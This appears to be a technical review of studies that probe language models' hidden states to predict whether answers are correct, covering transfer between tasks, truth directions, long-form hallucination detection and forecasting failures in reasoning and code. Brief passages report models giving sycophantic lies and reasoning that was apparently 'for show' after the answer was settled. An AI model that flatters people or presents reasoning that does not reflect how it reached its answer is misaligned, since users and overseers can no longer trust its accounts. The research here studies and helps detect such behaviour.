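A question-only probe, whether it predicts correctness or variation, gives every answer to a question the same score. To distinguish "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" from "The capital of Connecticut is New Haven", a probe has to use hidden states at or after the tokens that name the city.

Orgad and colleagues measured how much the answer's own tokens help a probe predict wrong answers. Their study was released in October 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, and several later studies of transfer build on it. They used Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base and a chat version, and ten datasets that included trivia, film casts, arithmetic problems, film reviews and pronoun puzzles. The models wrote free-form responses, so the answer could appear anywhere in the text.

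### Finding the exact answer tokens

The exact answer tokens are the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they are the tokens of "Hartford". Replacing "iconic" with "old" would not affect whether the answer is correct.

For tasks with a few possible answers, the researchers used simple rules to locate the answer's tokens. For open questions, a program first searched the response for the reference answer. If it was missing, the chat version of Mistral-7B extracted the short answer, with up to five attempts. The researchers dropped questions where this failed.

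This procedure uses the answer key to find where a correct answer starts and ends, but uses a language model to do this for most wrong answers. If the language model tended to include an extra word, a probe could learn to detect the extra word instead of the error. In a check on 1,000 trivia questions, each of the four models extracted 95% to 99% of its own answers, so a version without the answer key looks feasible.

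### How the signal changes along a response

Orgad and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer and token position, from the end of the question to the end of the response. The probes did well immediately after the question, then less well as the model began its sentence. Performance peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again near the end of the response, but stayed below that peak. The best layers were usually in the middle or later part of the network.

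The table gives AUROC for the chat version of Mistral-7B. Instead of a probe, the last column uses the lowest logit (the model's raw output score for a token) among the exact answer tokens.

| Dataset | End of question | Last exact answer token | Last generated token | Lowest answer logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Pronouns (Winobias) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
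| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Questions with a passage (Natural Questions) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The answer token adds 0.20 on Math but only 0.01 on film reviews. Under greedy decoding the question already determines the answer, but a linear probe can't do the model's arithmetic in advance. By the answer token the model has done the arithmetic, and any error can show up in the hidden state. Judging a film review takes fewer steps, which may be why so much of the signal is already present at the end of the question. When the base version of Mistral-7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, AUROC even fell, from 0.88 at the end of the question to 0.84 at the answer.

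The probe's advantage over output probabilities also depends on the model. On TriviaQA, the lowest probability among the answer tokens scored 0.85 for base Mistral and 0.82 for base Llama, about the same as the probes (0.84 and 0.82). For the chat versions, the probes stayed at 0.85 and 0.83, while the best probability or logit scores were 0.75 and 0.79. Chat training seems to have made the output probabilities, but not the hidden states, less informative about trivia errors.

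### Training on one task and testing on another

To measure transfer, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Two of their choices favoured transfer. They used the token and layer that worked best on the test dataset, and they reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.30 on a new task counted as 0.70. Reversing the scores is reasonable for finding out whether the information is present, but someone without labelled answers from the new task wouldn't know to do it.

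Most of the results were above 0.5, but most of this apparent transfer between tasks vanished when the researchers subtracted the AUROC of the lowest answer logit on the same test set. On TriviaQA, the logit's AUROC is 0.75 for the chat version of Mistral, so a probe trained on another task that reached 0.72 would do worse than a method that needs no training.

Some transfer remained after the subtraction. Probes carried over among the factual datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and film casts) and among the common-sense ones. A probe trained on trivia also worked better on Math than a probe trained on Math did on trivia, which the researchers could not explain. However, the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia failed on GSM8K, another mathematics test.

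Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many skill-specific signals of truth and no universal one. The subtraction supports the more practical conclusion that a probe trained on an unrelated task is rarely worth using when output probabilities are available. Two scores can have the same AUROC but misrank different answers, so the transferred probe might contain information that the logits lack. Testing this would require a classifier that combines the probe with the logits.

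Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar grouping with seven datasets and three other chat models. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but the biology and mathematics probes did not transfer to other datasets.

Changing who wrote the text can hurt a probe's performance as much as changing the task. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues studied models that write from a given source. Their probes transferred poorly between tasks, and also from errors that people had edited into a text to errors the model had made itself. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in a small pilot on TruthfulQA. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied right and wrong answers, but the difference-of-means direction from those answers scored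 0.477 on answers the model had generated, slightly below chance.

### Is there a general direction for truth?

Earlier work had suggested that hidden states contain a direction specific to truth. Marks and Tegmark argued in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that probes for true and false statements carry over between topics and sentence structures. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) that two directions are enough to handle both plain and negated statements.

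These claims don't directly contradict Orgad and colleagues. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) distinguishes the truth of a statement that the model reads from the correctness of an answer that it writes. When a model reads that Paris is in Germany, the statement conflicts with what it has learned. But its own wrong answers often come from what it has learned, so there may be no conflict to detect.

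Even for statements, Poulis and colleagues found that transfer depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning that the probes almost always scored false sentences above true ones. A probe that detects only whether the city and country match would do this, because "Paris is not in France" names a matching pair but is false. From the middle layers onwards, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

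This affects how to interpret the two truth directions that Bürger and colleagues described, a general one and one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the pair as a stage in the model's processing. They also found that the truth of arithmetic statements became decodable in later layers than that of simple facts, and that telling the model to judge correctness changed the directions.

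Probes carry over more easily to statements that combine simple facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on single facts also worked on pairs joined by "and", and somewhat less well on pairs joined by "or". Poulis and colleagues describe these probes' transfer to question-answering benchmarks as weaker.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the positive and negative results. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes were close to chance (about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model changed its answer after a supposed expert stated a different one. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that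 a true statement was the unexpected one.

A single probe trained on all these domains did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues infer that directions of different generality coexist, and that a probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of them. The joint probe's success shows that a shared direction exists, but the probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on, so it could still fail on a new one.

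Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of their datasets and tested it on the seventh. Performance dropped substantially whichever dataset they held out. They then used labels from the held-out dataset to find the best weighted sum of the six separate directions, but this also fell short. A probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as one trained on the target dataset alone. One probe can therefore serve several tasks if it is trained on labelled answers from each, but training on varied data did not replace labels from the new task.

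*The Confidence Manifold* also recommends training on several datasets, after its probes trained on TruthfulQA failed on HaluEval, a set of questions with supplied answers. Those probes scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, though that score may also reflect how the dataset's wrong answers were written. The study left HaluEval out of its transfer average because the format is so different, so the average excludes the hardest case.

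### What the angle between two probes means

Many of these studies describe the directions for different tasks as nearly orthogonal, based on their cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles. Azizian and colleagues found values below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks and above 0.7 between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two of the sets that transferred well. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" is a loose description of some pairs. Lee and colleagues report an average of about 0.12 between datasets, which is small but well above the 0.013 expected for random directions with the same number of dimensions.

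Ordinary cosine can also mislead, because it counts entries of the hidden state that barely vary. Ying and colleagues use a weighted version:

similarity = (wA · Σ wB) / √[(wA · Σ wA)(wB · Σ wB)]

Here wA and wB are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, so they seem to point in opposite directions. But their weighted similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, because the second entry hardly varies, and the two probes rank almost all answers the same way.

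The weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising given that the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained for the test domain and was nearly perfect there, so a probe with matching scores must also do well.

Low similarity doesn't explain why transfer fails, either. Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found an average cosine of 0.85 between the halves' directions, compared with 0.12 between datasets. They take this difference as evidence that different datasets contain different types of hallucination. But both halves also share a style of question and answer, and a probe that relied on that style would give similar directions too, so the result is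 consistent with either explanation.

### Probes on long answers

A long response can contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, so one label for the whole text isn't enough. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) labels individual names, dates, citations and similar details. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each one and marked whether it found support. In this study, details without support count as hallucinations, even when the search was inconclusive.

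The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In passages with planted errors, the system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe to score every token, and took the highest score within a detail as the score for that detail. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. They also trained a version with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the model's own computation, so it isn't a probe in the strict sense. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.3 70B:

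| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Obeso and colleagues trained probes on trivia and long factual answers, and held out HealthBench and MATH for testing. The result on MATH therefore looks like the kind of transfer that Orgad and colleagues rarely found. The larger model and the roughly 25,000 varied training responses may have helped. The scoring may also have helped, because each solution got the highest score of any of its tokens. That maximum tends to rise with length, and longer solutions may be wrong more often. The main comparison has no baseline that uses length alone. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy did slightly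 better on MATH than the linear probe (0.852 against 0.845).

Probes trained on short answers did not work as well on long ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, they scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, however many short examples they had. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when applied to short ones. Short answers are much easier to label, so this asymmetry makes it harder to build a useful probe for long text.

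The adapter versions could also detect errors in text by other models, usually scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Most of their signal therefore can't depend on the internal state of the model that wrote the text. Ashuach and colleagues found much the same for question-only probes.

A linear probe adds almost no computation, because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect hallucinations in long answers, using open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well as methods that sample many responses, with up to 100 times less computation.

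The probes still make many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported details in long factual answers, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones, and the adapter version caught 72%. Labelling details one at a time also works badly for false connections between real things, such as "Obama was born in Chicago", where the person and the city are both real. Cheang and colleagues' probes also had trouble with errors of this kind.

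### Do more complex probes work better?

Lee and colleagues compared a plain logistic probe with twelve more elaborate designs. Some tracked how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, and others converted it into scores for words in the vocabulary. Within a dataset, the logistic probe reached an AUROC of 0.952, while eleven of the designs ranged from 0.680 to 0.890. The twelfth aligns one dataset with another, so it has no comparable score. The researchers built these designs to test particular ideas, so the comparison doesn't rank the best published systems. They also ran the official code for three published designs, and the best, CLAP, reached 0.928.

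A small neural network came within 0.002 of the logistic probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Averaging probes from five layers raised AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.954, though it avoids having to pick the best layer. Strengthening the penalty on large weights mattered more, raising a last-layer probe on chat models from 0.889 to 0.921. A new design can therefore seem better just because the older one was poorly tuned.

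The direction given by the difference between the two class means reached 0.834 on its own, which is 0.334 above chance. The logistic probe was 0.452 above chance, so this one direction gives about three-quarters of the probe's above-chance performance. The paper's description of the signal as overwhelmingly dominated by this direction is therefore too strong.

Much of the rest comes from the correlations that a difference of means ignores. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for them by using the weights

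w = Σ⁻¹ (difference between the class means)

where Σ is now the covariance within each class. With 3,584 entries, Σ contains about 6.4 million distinct numbers, and TruthfulQA supplied only 4,135 examples for estimating them. A method called shrinkage reduces the noise by pulling the estimate towards a simpler matrix. With it, AUROC rose to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

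Which probe is best depends partly on the amount of training data. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that with about 50 labelled examples, a mean-based direction came within 2.1 percentage points of a logistic probe's accuracy. Fifty examples are too few to learn much about the correlations between hidden-state dimensions, so the logistic probe gains little over the mean-based direction. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a method restricted to three directions did better with up to 200 examples, and the full logistic probe did better with 500 or more.

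These comparisons used finished texts that the models had not written. On long answers that the models wrote themselves, Obeso and colleagues' adapters beat the linear probe's AUROC by about 0.04. Unrestricted adapters can change what the model writes. With a penalty on such changes, Llama 3.1 8B's output stayed close to the original, and the adapters still reached an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.854 for the linear probe.

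## Can failure be forecast when the model reasons or writes code?

When a model recalls a capital city, it has usually done most of the computation by the time it has processed the question. When it solves an equation or writes a program, it computes the answer as it writes. Each token becomes input for later ones, so a sign error halfway through can spoil a solution that was correct until then. Two attempts at the same problem can therefore end differently, and a probe that reads only the hidden states from the question can't predict which one will fail.

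Bulut found many such open cases by cutting off two small models' solutions to MATH competition problems and having the models finish each one several times. Of 148 partial solutions that had led to a correct answer in one to three of four attempts, 55 were still undecided after eight attempts, with three to five correct answers. For one of the models, success also depended on the token limit. Ministral-3 3B solved none of 42 problems from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10% to 12% on its own set of problems. A forecast of failure therefore applies to a particular model and token limit.

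### Code, before the first token

A hidden state from before generation can predict fairly well whether a model's code will pass its tests. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, from June 2026, uses 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that come with tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct passed the tests on its first attempt for 40.1% of the tasks. A logistic probe on a single hidden state per task, taken at the prompt's last token, predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

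To check whether the probe was only measuring length, the study removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states. For each of the 2,560 entries, it fitted a straight line on the training tasks and kept only what the line did not explain:

residual = entry − (a + b × prompt length)

Suppose the line for one entry has a = 1 and b = 0.002. It predicts 2.0 for a 500-token prompt, so if the actual value is 2.3, the probe receives the residual, 0.3. On the training tasks, any weighted sum of these residuals is uncorrelated with length. A new probe trained on the residuals still reached 0.842.

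A straight-line adjustment for length can't remove a curved effect, such as failures that become common only among very long prompts. But three more flexible models that predicted success from length alone scored at most 0.657, so a leftover effect of length is unlikely to explain much of the 0.842.

A bigger concern is that the study includes easy, medium and hard tasks from LiveCodeBench but doesn't use these difficulty labels as a baseline. It also has no baseline for topic or wording. Lugoloobi and colleagues did compare their probes on LiveCodeBench with a classifier that used only word frequencies in the task description. They counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. The table gives AUROC for three of their models.

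| Model | Tasks solved | Probe | Word frequencies | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Word frequencies predicted failure almost as well as the probe for two models and better than it for the third, while length was a much worse predictor. Much of the gap between 0.657 and 0.842 in the June study could therefore come from information in the task's text, as with the shortcuts in factual questions.

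The June study also limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which tasks need long solutions. The model failed 266 tasks on its first attempt and fixed only 20 of them in up to four more attempts, although each new prompt included the failed program and the error message. For most of these tasks, the outcome seems to depend more on the task than on chance in a single attempt, which may help explain why the forecast works so early.

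### Partway through the reasoning

Forecasts made from the question get weaker when a model reasons at length, as Lugoloobi and colleagues found with GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics. At the highest reasoning effort, their linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76, so part of the signal may have become harder for a linear probe to use. But when they predicted the share of successful attempts, the network did worse than the linear probe.

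A probe can also use hidden states from the reasoning itself. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that often reach an answer and then try again. They split the reasoning into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each chunk ended with an intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted these answers and marked them right or wrong. The probe used the hidden state at the end of a chunk, when the model had already written the answer, and reached an AUROC of 0.84 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH.

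Zhang and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict if the next intermediate answer would be correct before the model produced it, using hidden states from earlier in the chunk. The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway and 74% at the 95% mark, and it peaked at 79% near the end. Most of the improvement came at the start and just before the answer.

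These figures don't show how early a model's success becomes predictable. The model often rechecks an earlier chunk's answer in a later chunk, so the hidden state near the start of the later chunk can already reflect a finished answer. The comparison also lacks a baseline for problem difficulty. Bulut predicts that adding one and comparing answers to the same problem would substantially shrink the reported results.

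The end-of-chunk probes transferred well between similar tasks. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K's school problems, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on GSM8K itself. The MATH probe still scored 0.76 on the harder AIME competition problems, but its probabilities were off by 0.28 on average. A probe trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

In *What Am I Missing?*, a model stops partway through a mathematics problem and writes a question about its own reasoning. A probe on the hidden states before and after this question predicted the rate of correct final answers, with Brier scores from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. Part of this improvement may reflect the larger model's higher accuracy, since even a constant forecast of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09 for a model that is right 90% of the time.

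### The first few tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether a probe could predict success almost as soon as the model began reasoning. The study used 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems and averaged the final-layer hidden states of the last four tokens at various points in the reasoning. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the best baseline, which combined next-token uncertainty with text length.

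Including equal numbers of easy and hard problems doesn't control for difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so 73% of its correct answers were on easy problems and 82% of its wrong answers were on hard ones. A forecast based only on a problem's group would have an AUROC of (0.73 + 0.82)/2, or about 0.77. Within the groups, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, though problems in the same group still differ in difficulty.

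The token limit is another problem. David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, which left 566 of the 1,500 unfinished. Long solutions were mostly labelled wrong, so the probe may have learned to predict length. The probe also seems to get worse later in the reasoning. David attributes this to the easy problems being finished by then, since the probe is less accurate on the mostly hard problems that remain.

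Bulut rebuilt this test with public data in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per solution. Across problems, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, almost the same as David's. But when Bulut compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough of both, the AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. Ranking solutions by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.981 across problems, without hidden states.

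Even the score across problems fell quickly, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens on. Bulut suggests that the first hidden states contain information about the problem's difficulty from the prompt, and that this information fades as the model writes. David's probe stayed near 0.8 for about 100 tokens. The different model and much shorter token limit may explain the difference.

On a few problems, successful and failed attempts did differ early. Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and three of the probes reached 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. On two of those three problems, failed solutions were four to six times shorter than successful ones, because the model sometimes answered with almost no reasoning.

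### A looped model before it states an answer

Kirin's study of looped models, first posted in July 2026 and rewritten that November, found an early signal more often. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times. Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters, runs its 48 layers four times per token, so a probe can use a layer's hidden state from each pass. Kirin took the hidden states of three layers on all four passes and averaged them over the text so far.

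The questions were synthetic logic puzzles that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model answered each one four times. To stop before the model had stated an answer, Kirin chose the latest point at which the model had not yet stated a conclusion in at least 75% of the training answers, which was 48 tokens. This choice did not take into account which answers were correct. An automatic check removed the answers that already contained a conclusion by that point.

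On the first set of 599 questions, a probe on the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens written so far. The test included 412 answers, 45 of them wrong.

Question difficulty could explain this gap, because the model makes more errors on puzzles that need more proof steps. Kirin therefore generated a second set of 1,164 harder questions and added the six facts mentioned earlier about each question, including the correct option, to the baseline.

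| Test at 48 tokens | Baseline | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token probabilities as baseline | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Second set, token probabilities as baseline | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Second set, with six facts about the question | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |

With these facts included, the baseline predicted correctness as well as the hidden states did. Kirin calls the remaining gain of 0.053 unresolved. Its 95% interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random divisions of the questions for cross-validation. Correcting how the probe's inputs were merged may also account for part of the drop from 0.153.

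The probe scored a correct answer higher than a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't help the probe here because it is the same for both answers. In a larger check with 237 pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 71%.

The signal seems to reflect how soon the model will answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. This fits Bulut's cases of answering without reasoning. The first tokens may show that the model is about to answer too quickly, but not which mistake it will make.

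The hidden states are a convenient source for the forecast, but on these puzzles they appear to contain little that a good classifier couldn't get from the text. A classifier that used only the words and characters of the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, about the same as the probe. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, ranked 72% correctly.

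The result may also be specific to this task and model. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, which is consistent with chance. On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an earlier version of the model, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval from 46% to 67%.

Kirin also used the repeated passes to test when information about answer quality becomes available. The test ranked finished candidate answers, so it wasn't a forecast. At layer 8, a probe picked one of the best candidates 40% of the time after the first pass, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance. At layers 16 and 24, a probe trained on the fourth pass worked about as well on the first pass as a probe trained on the first pass, so the first pass seems to contain a weak version of the same signal. Similar probes also worked on a standard model, so such a signal doesn't require repeated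 passes.

### Which failures does a probe miss?

Even a probe applied to finished reasoning detects some failures better than others. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong solutions by whether the model could still have succeeded. They restarted Qwen3 models from many points in each solution and measured how often the new continuations were correct. They counted a point as recoverable if this rate was above 10% there or at any later point tested.

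Some solutions were unrecoverable from the start. Others were recoverable at every point tested, so another attempt might have worked. The rest became unrecoverable at a particular step.

A probe trained on final correctness reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. A classifier based on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. For the larger model, the probe assigned a probability of at least 50% of being correct to 47% of the wrong solutions that were recoverable throughout. That share was 81% for solutions ruined by one step, and nearly as high for those that were hopeless from the start. The probe therefore missed failures most often where trying again was least likely to help.

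This pattern depends on how the probe is built. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same layers, labeling wrong solutions with the success rates of the restarts. This probe tended to give lower scores to solutions ruined by one step than to those that stayed recoverable, the reverse of the first probe's ordering. The two probes also differed in other parts of their training, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

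No single probe located the step that made the solution wrong better than a rule that used only the solution's length and always guessed a late step. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find that step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs.

### Knowing which answer is coming

Predicting which answer a model will give is different from predicting whether it will be right. If a probe shows that the model is about to choose option B, that helps forecast an error only if we already know B is wrong. A probe can forecast failure on a hard problem without predicting which wrong answer the model will give.

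In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which multiple-choice option a model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The probes combined the hidden states of earlier tokens, using learned weights. Linear probes on a single token performed near chance.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often predict the final option from the start of the reasoning, long before another model could do so from the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe gave the final option a probability of at least 90% at every step. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had already settled on an answer and that the rest of the reasoning was for show. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started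 near chance and improved gradually, so the reasoning seems to have contributed more to the answer.

A model can still change its answer when probe confidence is high. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2. The model then identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) offers another explanation for successful answer probes: the hidden state has to contain whatever the model is about to write. The paper tests this on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. In Qwen3.5-4B's correct responses, a probe identified the final answer 18.2% of the time, about chance, sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

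They then looked at points where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate that came next, and another predicted the final answer:

| | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Next candidate mentioned | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| Final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

When Han and colleagues added a weak artificial signal for the final answer to the hidden states, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7%, so it could detect that kind of signal. The model might still represent its final answer in a form that the probe misses. These tests include only correct responses, so they can't show whether errors are predictable.

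Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They had Qwen3-8B reason at length about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and used a probe that combined all the hidden states so far. The probe could now predict both the next option mentioned and the final answer, but it predicted the final answer much better. Its accuracy was 62.8 percentage points above always guessing the most common letter for the final answer, compared with 23.0 points for the next option. The advantage for the final answer was already 40.2 points before the reasoning had mentioned any option, so the probe was not just detecting the next word.

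The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and tested different points. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but some of their probes failed to train on the puzzles, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

On the 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

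## Can a probe pick out the right answer when the model gives a wrong one?

A probe trained to predict the model's choice, like Han and colleagues', will usually repeat the model's errors. But if a model gives different answers when asked the same question many times, a probe trained to predict correctness can score each one, and the highest score may go to a right answer that the model seldom gives. The hidden states would then contain information that the model's usual answer doesn't reflect.

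A test of whether a probe can pick out the right answer has to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Predicting errors isn't enough, because a probe can do that by detecting that the model is guessing.

### Choosing among 30 sampled answers

Orgad and colleagues ran an early version of this test. They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by how the answers repeated:

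- Consistently correct: at least half of the answers are right.
- Consistently incorrect: the same wrong answer makes up at least half.
- Two competing answers: a right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, and their counts differ by no more than five.
- Many answers: there are more than ten different answers.
- Refusals: the model declines at least half the time.

The types can overlap, and together they covered 96% of the errors that the chat version of Mistral-7B made on TriviaQA. A probe on the greedy answer's hidden states predicted the "many answers" type with an AUROC of 0.84, but the "consistently incorrect" type with only 0.67. The lower score fits Tan and colleagues' finding that repeated errors are hard to detect.

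For the selection test, Orgad and colleagues scored all 30 answers with their correctness probe and chose the highest-scoring one. They compared this with the greedy answer, a random sample and the most frequent answer. The table shows how often each method chose a right answer for chat Mistral on TriviaQA.

| Questions | Greedy | Random | Most frequent | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
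| Mostly correct | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Consistently incorrect, right answer sampled | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| Two competing answers | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| Many answers, right one sampled | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| Many answers, right one never sampled | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In three of these rows, the probe's choice beat the greedy answer by 33 to 46 percentage points. The paper's text attributes one of the large gains to questions with many answers, none of them right. That must be a mistake, because a probe can only choose among the sampled answers, and the paper's tables give zero for that type. The gain belongs to questions where the right answer appeared at least once.

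When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. The probe chose Blaenavon, which is the right answer.

The gains by type overstate the probe's usefulness. The most frequent answer scores zero on consistently incorrect questions by definition, and sorting questions by type requires the answer key. Someone without the key would have to use the probe on every question, including the mostly correct ones, where it did 10 points worse than the most frequent answer. Over all TriviaQA questions, the probe beat the most frequent answer by 4 points for chat Mistral and 2 points for chat Llama 3 8B, but did 3 points worse for base Mistral. The gains on Math were larger for Mistral (from 57% to 70% for the chat version), but chat Llama scored 91% with either method.

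The random baseline is also weak for consistently incorrect questions, since a random sample will usually be the repeated wrong answer. Winobias provides a better comparison because each of its pronoun puzzles has only two candidate answers, so when both have appeared among the samples, a coin toss between them is right half the time. On the consistently incorrect puzzles where the right answer had appeared, the probe chose it 54% of the time for chat Mistral and 65% to 70% of the time for the other three models. So the probe was useful for three of the models, but much less than its gain over a random sample suggests.

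### Defining hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the comparison into a definition. For a given question, they take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer, and ask how often a score puts the right one higher:

K = pairs with the right answer scored higher / all right–wrong pairs

K is essentially an AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a miss instead of half.

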